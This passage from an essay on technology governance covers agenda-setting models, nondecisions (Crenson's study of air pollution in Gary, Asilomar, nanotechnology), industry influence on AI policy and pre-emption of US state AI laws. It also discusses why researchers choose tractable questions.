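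### When delay is harmless and when it is fatal

Jones and Baumgartner also describe a simulation in which whatever a government fails to deal with accumulates and adds to the pressure for later action. In a hypothetical case, a problem grows by 1 unit a year, and an institution acts only when the backlog reaches 4.

| Year | Growth of the problem | Proportional response | Delayed response | Backlog after delayed response |
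|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The delayed response in year 4 exactly matches the backlog, though it looks like an overreaction because it is four times that year's growth. The institution would be overreacting if it responded with 6 units to a backlog of 4, perhaps because politicians were trying to outdo one another. Comparing annual spending with annual growth doesn't show whether the institution is catching up or overreacting.

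Delay can even save money. Suppose each unit left over at the end of a year costs the public $10 million, and each new law costs $50 million to draft and enforce, whatever its size. The institution that waits has 1, 2 and 3 units left over at the end of the first three years, which cost $60 million, and passes one law, bringing the total to $110 million. The proportional institution passes four laws and spends $200 million. Waiting is cheaper as long as each leftover unit costs less than $25 million a year. For a slow problem that does little harm, such as outdated wording in a licensing code, it may be sensible to ignore it for years and then fix everything at once.

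The same habit is disastrous when damage becomes irreversible before the problem reaches the threshold for action. If a weakening dam will fail at a backlog of 3, an institution that waits for 4 will act a year too late. Even without a breaking point, waiting does harm when a problem grows rapidly. One that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 4 in its third year. If passing a law takes another year, the problem will have grown to 8 by then, whereas prompt action would have dealt with it at 1.

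Some risks never build up a visible backlog, and when an outcome is severe but unlikely, the first unmistakable sign may be the disaster itself. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance each year of releasing a deadly virus. The chance of no release in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A regulator who waits for a release before acting will most likely do nothing for the whole decade, although the expected harm is the same every year.

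### Bad timing or a lasting bias?

The main objection to using this model to criticise technology governance is that it explains bad timing, while critics complain of a lasting bias towards minor issues. In the first example, both institutions deal with 4 units in four years. Adding a second problem doesn't create such a bias. Suppose that one problem grows by 2 units a year and another by 1, and the institution deals with each when its backlog reaches 4. Over 12 years, it acts on the larger problem six times and on the smaller one three times, spending 24 and 12 units of effort, the same ratio as the harms. Either issue could look peripheral in a particular year, but not over the whole period.

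The objection is weaker against the cubed version of the model, in which nothing accumulates. A problem that produces four separate signals of size 1 gets a total response of 4, while a problem that produces a single signal of size 4 gets a response of 64. If harm is proportional to the signals, both problems do the same total harm, but the sudden one gets 16 times as much effort. The result is a lasting bias towards dramatic problems over steady ones. This would help explain why American regulators studied huge pipe breaks and neglected small leaks, but not a preference for bicycle sheds, which are neither dramatic nor dangerous.

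Letting problems build up before acting can also produce a lasting bias if officials see some harms more clearly than others. Suppose that two problems each grow by 1 unit a year, but officials can't see half of one of them. They act on each problem when its visible backlog reaches 4 units, and deal only with the part they see. Over eight years, they deal with all 8 units of the visible problem but only 4 of the half-hidden one, and the other 4 never count towards the threshold. A country that records factory deaths but not deaths from pollution could make this mistake indefinitely.

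So the model can accommodate a lasting bias, but only with an added reason why some issues face a higher threshold every time. Organised opposition could be that reason, and Jones and Baumgartner already allow the threshold to depend on who campaigns. In *Agenda Setting and the Politics of Information*, a 2016 symposium on a later book by the same pair, Eric Patashnik says that the suppression of information and the role of vested interests need much more attention. Another contributor, Kathleen Knight, explains the book's argument that American leaders slowed the growth of government partly by restricting the search for new problems, and that the neglected problems then built up towards a later upheaval. If leaders restrict the search selectively, the result is closer to a nondecision than to a shortage of time.

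The way a government looks for problems can also create an unintended bias. Baumgartner and Jones argue in that book that diverse groups are better at discovering problems, while a centralised group of experts is better at solving them. A regulator who relies on the same few specialists for both tasks may keep missing the same kinds of problem, however much time the specialists have.

### AI since ChatGPT

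In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. The release became a focusing event for AI, though it was a product launch rather than an accident. Researchers had been improving language models for years, and in terms of Jones and Baumgartner's model, the public noticed the accumulated progress all at once.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, they judged that only 74 were really about it. Three researchers split these up and recorded whether each article's central argument concerned no risk, a short-term risk (a concrete, present problem) or a long-term risk (including hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence).

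Articles about short-term risks became more prominent from 2022 onwards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models, and much of the international coverage that followed was about human extinction. The greater prominence of short-term risks therefore suggests that focusing events don't simply favour the most dramatic interpretation. In the model's terms, ChatGPT made the AI signal stronger without determining how people would weight its different dimensions. But there were only 74 articles, and the line between short and long term depended on each reader's judgement.

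Swedish politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, academics wrote 31, and academics and company staff wrote four more together. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite led the debate and that the parties were relatively quiet. Newspaper text is therefore a poor guide to the government's agenda in this case. A country can debate AI actively in public while its parliament does little, perhaps because members expect the European Union to act for them.

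The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The launch may have changed the law's contents and urgency, but it did not put AI on the Commission's agenda. The press was also discussing AI's risks before ChatGPT. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen of English-language news, mainly American, in which 47% of the articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks, although mentions of risk had fallen by 2020 and 2021. They also cite Xian and colleagues, who found that later coverage of chatbots and similar systems spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. A technical breakthrough shows what AI can do, but it is only indirect evidence of how much harm AI does.

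The AI summits seem at first to roughly follow Downs's cycle of alarm, ambition and then a loss of interest in the difficult part. Britain called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and the declaration there warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, in Seoul, governments were still promising thresholds for severe risks, but the text of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 left them out. The 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. The most capable AI systems kept improving throughout, so governments can't have lost interest because the problem was shrinking.

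Other explanations fit the summits equally well. Each summit had a different host, and hosts choose themes that suit their own economies and voters. Kingdon would look at the politics stream, because several governments, including the British and American ones, changed between Bletchley and Paris. Hilgartner and Bosk would look for competing issues, such as economic growth. Jessica Galissaire's explanation for the weak text in Paris is that large groups of countries can agree only on platitudes, which could be true even if interest had not faded. With four meetings, four hosts and a growing list of subjects, nobody can tell from the declarations which explanation is right.

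Governments' actions at home are better evidence. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test advanced systems, and it was still operating after the Paris summit as the AI Security Institute. This resembles Peters and Hogwood's finding that a burst of attention often leaves behind an organisation that outlasts it. If Downs's cycle were the whole explanation, the institute should have lost staff and influence as the summits changed their theme, whereas it could have kept growing if the hosts' preferences explain the declarations.

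Unauthorised actions by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are a better test of the model than summits because they can become public suddenly, at a time officials can't choose. The model predicts that several committees and agencies will take up such an incident at once, even if specialists' warnings years earlier got little response. Counting hearings in the following month would confirm only that politicians had noticed. To find out whether they overreacted, a researcher would have to compare the new rules with the total accumulated danger, including near misses, and not only with the damage from that incident. The researcher would also have to count the inspectors still at work a few years later, when other issues dominated the news, to see whether the attention had lasted.

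## Issues that are kept off the agenda

An issue can wait for years simply because officials are busy. It can also wait because someone benefits from the delay and can prolong it. A factory owner who expects to win a council vote on smoke control may still prefer that the vote never take place, because the neighbours would learn from the debate what they are breathing. If he prevents the vote, his influence won't appear in the voting record. Political scientists developed the idea of the nondecision to describe this kind of power, and then had to work out how to find evidence of it.

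### Power without a vote

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that every form of organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. He called this the "mobilization of bias". A city council that invites only property owners to its meetings will talk a lot about property taxes and very little about rents, even if no councillor is hostile to tenants.

In the early 1960s, researchers mostly studied power by looking at who won disputes over policy. Robert Dahl, who examined political decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, judged people's influence by how often they got an important policy adopted or vetoed someone else's. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that this method misses disputes that never begin. They imagined a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear that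 his colleagues will think him disloyal, expect no one to support him, or believe that the institution would never act on his proposals. His silence protects the policy, though the minutes show no conflict. Mr Brickworth also kept quiet in Parkinson's finance committee, but only because explaining a reactor would have been tedious and awkward.

Bachrach and Baratz later defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, whether the challenge is open or still hidden. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) describes when they thought this could happen. People may never dare to voice a demand. If they voice it, opponents may keep it quiet or block it before it reaches the body that could act on it. If that fails, officials can weaken the measure when they carry it out.

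An issue is overlooked when nobody has raised it and nothing has blocked it. If a ministry has no rules on drones because nobody there has thought about them, a letter from an airport should be enough to start work on them. If the ministry has been protecting a drone manufacturer, officials will suppress the letter or punish its author. American regulators' neglect of small leaks in reactors before Three Mile Island looks more like the first case, unless someone can show that a person or a rule stopped the warnings because they were unwelcome.

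In practice the line is less clear, because Bachrach and Baratz did not think anyone had to suppress an issue on purpose. They thought that people who simply support the existing process can have the same effect without knowing that they have opponents. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that this confuses covert control with a general mobilisation of bias. The difference affects the remedy, since a council can replace a chairman who hides letters, but replacing him will not remove the bias if the council's procedures favour property owners.

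Lukes objected that Bachrach and Baratz still looked only for grievances that an observer could detect. He called Dahl's approach one-dimensional and theirs two-dimensional. He added a third dimension, in which the powerful prevent grievances from arising by shaping what other people want, for example by controlling information. Suppose that workers never complain about a chemical they handle. They may be afraid of dismissal, which fits the second dimension, or their employer may have hidden the danger from them, which fits the third. They may also know the risk and accept it for the pay, in which case nobody has suppressed anything.

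Bachrach and Baratz thought that when everyone seems to accept the status quo, no one can establish empirically whether the consensus is genuine, and they suggested leaving the question to philosophers. Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, warned that an analyst who claims to know people's "real" interests better than they do can never be proved wrong. An investigator can partly avoid this problem by giving workers who seem to accept the status quo the facts and a guarantee of their jobs, then asking them again whether they accept it.

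### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to detect a nondecision. It compares two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which had similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an air-pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, which had built both the city and its steelworks in 1906. East Chicago had several steel companies and no comparable party organisation when it acted against air pollution. Crenson found no public campaign by U.S. Steel against regulation. Local activists complained that its executives agreed that dirty air was bad but then took no position, which left the activists with nobody to argue against. Politicians guessed how the company would react and avoided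 the subject. When they finally drafted a law, they again considered the company's likely views.

Because the air was about equally dirty in both cities, greater need cannot explain why East Chicago acted sooner. East Chicago's law also shows that a steel city could pass one at the time. The most obvious remaining difference was Gary's dominant employer, and Crenson used interviews and local history to trace how it affected the city's politicians. He then used interviews with community leaders in 51 American cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, even after he allowed for how dirty the air was.

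Critics of this approach argued that nobody can observe a non-event. A city council fails to do many things every year, and most of these omissions have no interesting cause. If a citizen stays silent because he expects a hostile reaction, a researcher has no event to check. Bachrach and Baratz answered that nondecisions are themselves decisions, which can be observed. That answer doesn't help much with Gary, where Crenson couldn't point to a meeting at which anyone decided to keep pollution off the agenda. His comparison is a better reply, because it measures Gary's inaction as a 13-year delay in passing a law.

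Comparing two cities cannot show which of their differences caused the delay, though. A party machine may have avoided the issue of pollution for its own reasons, since clean air benefits everyone and can't be reserved for loyal supporters the way jobs and contracts can. The larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but the sample relies on what local leaders believed about industry's power, and they may have inferred that power partly from the lack of regulation.

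Gary's residents may also have preferred dirty air to losing their jobs. Lukes assumes that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that controlling pollution doesn't cause unemployment. In a city with one dominant employer, residents had good reason to fear that it would. Their dependence on U.S. Steel therefore fits both explanations, because it gave the company power over the agenda and also gave residents a sincere reason to leave the company alone.

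Firms in the region sometimes made the threat explicit. In 1969 Carl Weigand, a local air-pollution official, described how a company could call a councilman and say "we could move this operation", after which officials would not enforce the rules. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes him in its account of a smelter near Gary. His statement is a witness's account of a nondecision at the enforcement stage. It makes Crenson's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that U.S. Steel made such a call before 1962.

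### What the Asilomar organisers left out

Scientific meetings can exclude issues openly. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Researchers had suspended some experiments the year before at the request of a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg. At Asilomar they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

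The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, acknowledged in his opening remarks that the technique might be very powerful in biological warfare, but said that the meeting was not designed to address this. Paul Berg later defended the narrow agenda, arguing that the participants had only a few days, that laboratory safety was urgent because the experiments were about to restart, and that the other uses were still far off. Biologists could also hope to settle the question of safety among themselves.

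The organisers of the Asilomar meeting had an interest in keeping the agenda narrow, since they wanted to return to work and feared that outsiders would write the rules. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the meeting a letter arguing that laboratory staff and the public should share in the decisions with researchers. In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticised Asilomar as a model for governing gene editing, because the scientists had reduced a broad public question to the technical risks they knew how to manage.

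The organisers could reasonably say that governments already had a forum for discussing weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. But the convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union, whose scientists attended Asilomar, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. The biologists could not have inspected Soviet laboratories, but they could have started an earlier discussion about which results to publish and which military projects to refuse. Nobody can know whether that would have made a difference.

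Human genetic engineering did return to the agenda. In the 1980s the NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA began to review proposals for gene therapy, and the first approved American treatment trial began in 1990. Leaving the issue until later seems to have worked for treatments that affect only the patient, but less well for changes that children inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists had debated the practice at an international summit three years earlier.

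In February 2025, scientists and scholars from other fields met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, and this time the organisers made pathogen research and biological weapons one of the main themes. They evidently thought that a meeting about the future of biotechnology could no longer leave weapons for others to discuss. Their choice suggests that people who postpone an issue should set a date for returning to it, though it doesn't prove that Berg and Baltimore were wrong to put off weapons in 1975, when biologists could barely move a gene between bacteria.

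### Nanotechnology without assemblers

In nanotechnology, people disagreed about whether the excluded danger was possible. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by positioning reactive molecules. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape control and consume the natural world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2000, the US government began a large nanotechnology programme that mostly funded chemistry and materials science. Debate about risk came to focus on whether nanoparticles, such as those in sunscreens and coatings, could harm people who breathed or absorbed them.

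Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible because fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit where a reaction takes place and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied in an exchange published in 2003 that his designs used no such fingers, and he pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, as proof that molecular machines can assemble things. Smalley answered that biological machines need water and that this greatly limits what they can make, and he accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

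That last remark suggests that the dispute was about more than chemistry. Congress was writing a nanotechnology law at the time, and an early version would have required a study of molecular manufacturing. The law that President Bush signed in December 2003 instead required a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, a process chemists already knew was possible. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in 2004 that scientists and businesses had dismissed Drexler's idea because they feared that frightening stories would threaten their funding. If he was right about the motive, this comes close to Bachrach and Baratz's definition, because people with money at stake kept Congress from ordering a study that might have embarrassed them.

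The judgement could still be right even if the motive was suspicious. In 2004 the UK's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, which had no American programme to protect, reported that they had seen no evidence that self-replicating machines were feasible in the foreseeable future. They recommended research on nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into products. That same year, Drexler himself wrote with Chris Phoenix that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of the kind he described.

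Doubts about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible justified giving it much less attention, but they were a poor reason to avoid studying its feasibility. Suppose experts gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving within 30 years and thought it could then do $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $10 billion, which would easily justify a $1 million study but not a large inspectorate, since there would be nothing to inspect yet.

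Despite the change of wording, the US National Research Council examined Drexler's proposals in a 2006 report. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The issue was therefore never completely off the agenda. Some people probably did try to suppress it, but the decision to concentrate on nanoparticles was mostly right.

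### Industry's influence on the AI agenda

In AI, people who suspect a nondecision usually blame the companies that would have to obey the rules. In regulatory capture, special interests turn regulation to their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to companies having more money than the general public and more to gain from each rule. The imbalance is worse where technology changes quickly and regulators know less than the firms they regulate, as with AI. But *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that deskilling and addiction are neglected AI risks, points out that think tanks, campaign groups and academics also compete for policymakers' attention.

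In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, compared with 13 for advocacy, 10 for influence over academics and 9 for information management. The experts worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Their answers show what well-placed people had noticed or suspected before the fights over federal law in 2025 and 2026. They don't show how often companies succeeded, because several experts may have heard about the same lobbying campaign.

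Researchers can check more reliably whether authors disclosed their interests. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of the 17 people who wrote an article proposing "evidence-based" AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they alone don't show which recommendations, if any, would have been different without them.

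Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for influence in public statements by analysing six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages of the testimony by theme and found that companies promoted, and senators repeated, the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead so that American values prevail over Chinese ones.

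Leach draws on Lukes's third dimension of power, which works by shaping what people believe. A senator who believes that AI is inevitable won't try to slow it down, even if no lobbyist asks him not to. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach argues that these ideas drew attention away from present harms, including discrimination, scams and AI's energy use.

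Leach's evidence shows that senators and companies shared these ideas, but not that the senators got them from the companies. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle. The industry witness she quotes using the same image, William Dally of the chip-maker Nvidia, did not testify until the third hearing. People outside the companies also made grand claims. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a letter calling for a pause, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

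Industry's share of the witnesses also depends on how one counts. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but she classes only eight of the 21 witnesses as purely industry. The total rises to 13 if it includes everyone to whom she gives a past or present industry connection. One of the 13 is a former OpenAI employee who appeared at a hearing for insiders, a session the companies are unlikely to have chosen. At another hearing, publishers and broadcasters had a chance to speak about AI's effect on journalism.

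The senators also considered stricter rules than Leach's account implies. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop powerful models to get a licence, though Congress did not adopt the idea. If the subcommittee neglected energy use, one reason may be that its remit is privacy, technology and the law. To show that industry kept a topic off the agenda, a researcher would need evidence such as staff dropping a witness after a company complained, or a similar committee with less industry contact discussing the topic.

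### The attempts to override state AI laws

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, can keep an issue off the agenda in all 50 states at once. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions.

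| Date | Attempt | What became of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court and withholding some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones | In force, though critics say that the president lacks the authority to override state law |
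| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not enacted it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | The agency had asked for comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill to stop states imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas | Its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand |

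The moratorium would have been an unusually pure nondecision, because it would have stopped state legislatures from deciding without putting federal rules in place of theirs. The House bill combines pre-emption with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when the bill's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft with three years of pre-emption, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The group was objecting to a weak decision, whereas the moratorium would have left the issue undecided everywhere. Both kinds of measure can suit the industry.

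Supporters of a national standard can argue for it without opposing regulation. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, said that some state rules conflict. Some laws, for instance, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that could verify them. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers and his opponents agreed that more oversight is needed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety with the states. The National Governors Association had proposed a similar division on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

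Industry has had a lot of access but little success on pre-emption. The Senate voted against it almost unanimously, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA had asked him to veto it. Colorado is a more ambiguous case. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the state's 2024 AI Act, the governor signed a milder replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Legislators may have replaced the original law because the lawsuits frightened them or because they thought it was badly drafted.

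These public defeats also don't include the bills that nobody introduced. If a legislator in a poor state drops an idea because she is afraid of losing broadband money, no vote will record it, just as no vote recorded Gary's silence about smoke. Crenson's method could help. Suppose that legislators in states with a lot of broadband money at risk introduced an average of 30 AI bills per state in the year before the order and 18 in the year after, while in states with little at risk the average fell from 30 to 26. The drop would be 12 bills per state in the first group and four in the second, so the threat might explain the difference of eight. A researcher would still have to interview the legislators, because states that depend on federal money may differ in other ways.

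Procedural disputes can keep AI from getting a settled place on the agenda even when voters want action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The Democrats won both chambers and promised investigations. Yet some of their incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

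## Why researchers choose tractable questions

Officials can't put an issue on the agenda if nobody has told them about it. They can set a limit for a pollutant only after chemists learn to measure it, and they are unlikely to hold a hearing on a danger that no expert has described. If researchers avoid certain questions, officials will lack the answers even when they have plenty of time and face no lobbying.

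Critics often accuse researchers of the *streetlight effect*, which means searching where evidence is easy to get, whether or not the answer is likely to be there. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there, the man says he lost them in the park but is looking here because the light is better.

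Peter Medawar, a British immunologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1960, defended scientists who look for questions they can answer. He called research "the art of the soluble" and wrote that good scientists study "the most important problems they think they can solve". He added that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence.

These two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the man thinks there is a 20% chance that he dropped his keys under the light and an 80% chance that he dropped them in the park. If they are under the light, ten minutes of searching there would find them nine times out of ten. If they are in the park, the same search there would find them one time in twenty. He has an 18% chance of success under the light and a 4% chance in the park, so he should start under the light. If he finds nothing, another ten minutes there would succeed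 only about 2% of the time, compared with about 5% in the park, so he should now try the park or buy a torch. Similarly, a researcher can be right to start with an easy question but wrong to still be working on it ten years later.

### Safe projects and risky ones

Academics need publications to get jobs, grants and promotions. A question with ready data and an accepted method is more likely to produce a paper on time. Even a brilliant researcher working on a hard problem can look idle for years, as Andrew Wiles did while proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

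Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, looked for the effects of this pressure in biomedical chemistry. They took almost 6.5 million abstracts from 1934 to 2008 and counted two chemicals as linked if librarians had indexed the same article under both. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated earlier links, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

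These shares hardly changed, although the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of the unexplored links were probably worthless, but if scientists had been responding to the growing number of openings, one would expect the share of new links to have risen.

Riskier projects brought more citations, but only if they succeeded. The last column of this table shows how often the other projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations on average as a repeat project, assuming the repeat project has a 90% chance of publication.

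| Type of project | Mean citations if published | Chance of publication needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 90% |
| Adds a new link | 11.00 | 69% |
| Adds a new chemical | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed often enough to earn more citations than safer ones, and concluded that a scientist who cared only about citations would usually do best to keep studying known links between chemicals. They suggested that scientists who take the risk hope for exceptional recognition. Consistent with this, winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than their colleagues.

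The database contains only published work, so it can't show how often the risky projects failed. Novelty also differs from importance. An article confirming that a common drug damages the liver would count as a repeat, but it might save more lives than the discovery of a new chemical. The results show that scientists have reasons to choose safe questions, but not that those questions were the wrong ones.

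### Genes that nobody follows up

Genetics allows a better comparison, because biologists have some evidence of which genes matter. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of human genes, such as a gene's length and how much protein cells make from it, to predict how many publications each of 12,948 genes had. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Just 15 of the features gave a correlation of 0.61, and scientists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily researchers can study a gene with traditional methods.

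Researchers also continued to favor genes studied early. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to show signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or another trait in a genome-wide survey. But they received 13 times as much attention. That gap alone doesn't prove that researchers chose badly, because an important gene may take far more work to understand than an unimportant one.

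The funding pattern is harder to defend. A similar model predicted how much the NIH spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. When Stoeger and colleagues added 3,176 features on known links between genes and diseases, the correlation rose only to 0.73, and with those features alone it was 0.43. Ease of study and past research predicted funding better than medical relevance did. Known disease links are an imperfect measure of relevance, since researchers find them mostly in the genes they study. But this bias should have made the links better predictors of funding, so it can't explain why they did worse.

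Researchers write about familiar genes even when they have evidence about unfamiliar ones, so a lack of data isn't the whole explanation either. Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often pick out little-known ones. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a 2024 follow-up, researchers drop these genes when they summarise and write up the results, and later studies don't return to them. Following up a gene can take months or years, and *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* warns that a wrong choice can be especially damaging to the career of the person doing the work.

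Even early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers favored genes that were already well studied. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* compared early papers on the disease with genome-wide data. Researchers had passed over genes that were relevant according to the data but had received little study before the pandemic. The comparison was made in 2020, when nobody yet knew how important each gene was, and later work may have filled some of the gaps.

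### Undone science

The sociologists David Hess and Scott Frickel, with several colleagues, use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners or community groups consider worth doing but that nobody funds or completes.

People living beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana collected air samples in plastic buckets. Gwen Ottinger, who studied these campaigns, found that regulators could easily dismiss the results because each sample covered a few minutes, while the official health standards used averages over a day or a year. The residents wanted to know how short bursts of pollution affected them, but experts had done little research on that.

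Funders can also leave science undone deliberately. In 1996 the US Congress took $2.6 million from the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the amount the agency had spent on firearm injuries the year before. It also barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency largely stopped funding work on the subject until Congress provided new money in the budget for 2020. Researchers knew how to study gun deaths throughout this period, and the work resumed without any new method as soon as the money returned. Difficulty had not stopped it, so the gap was closer to a nondecision than to a streetlight effect.

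However, demand for research doesn't prove that the research would be valuable. Some campaigners kept calling for studies of vaccines and autism after several large studies had found no link. A list of undone science shows what particular groups want to know, but somebody still has to compare its items with the other work researchers could do.

### The value of one more researcher

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has a formula for such comparisons. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed an informal version around 2013 while looking for good uses of charitable money. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that version. It has three factors:

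- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done by one extra person or dollar. More simply, if a problem has size S and r units of effort solve a share p(r) of it, one more unit is worth about S × p′(r), where p′(r) is the extra share that this unit solves. In ordinary usage, "tractability" usually means p′(r), which combines the last two of the three factors.

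Suppose one problem has a size of 100 and another has a size of 1. One more researcher-year would remove 0.01% of the large problem, or 0.01 units, and 2% of the small one, or 0.02 units. The small problem is therefore the better choice. The large one would be better if a researcher-year could remove more than 0.02% of it.

The rate depends partly on how many people already work on the problem. If the large problem has 50 researchers, one more is a 2% increase. If each 1% increase removes 0.005% of the problem, the new researcher removes 0.01%. With five researchers, one more would be a 20% increase and remove 0.1%, ten times as much.

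This calculation assumes that early work achieves the most, which isn't always true. If work on a vaccine can't progress without a laboratory of 100 staff, a sixth researcher achieves nothing, however neglected the disease is. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the formula gives neglectedness too much weight. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed replacing that factor with "leverage", which also covers problems where later work achieves at least as much as early work.

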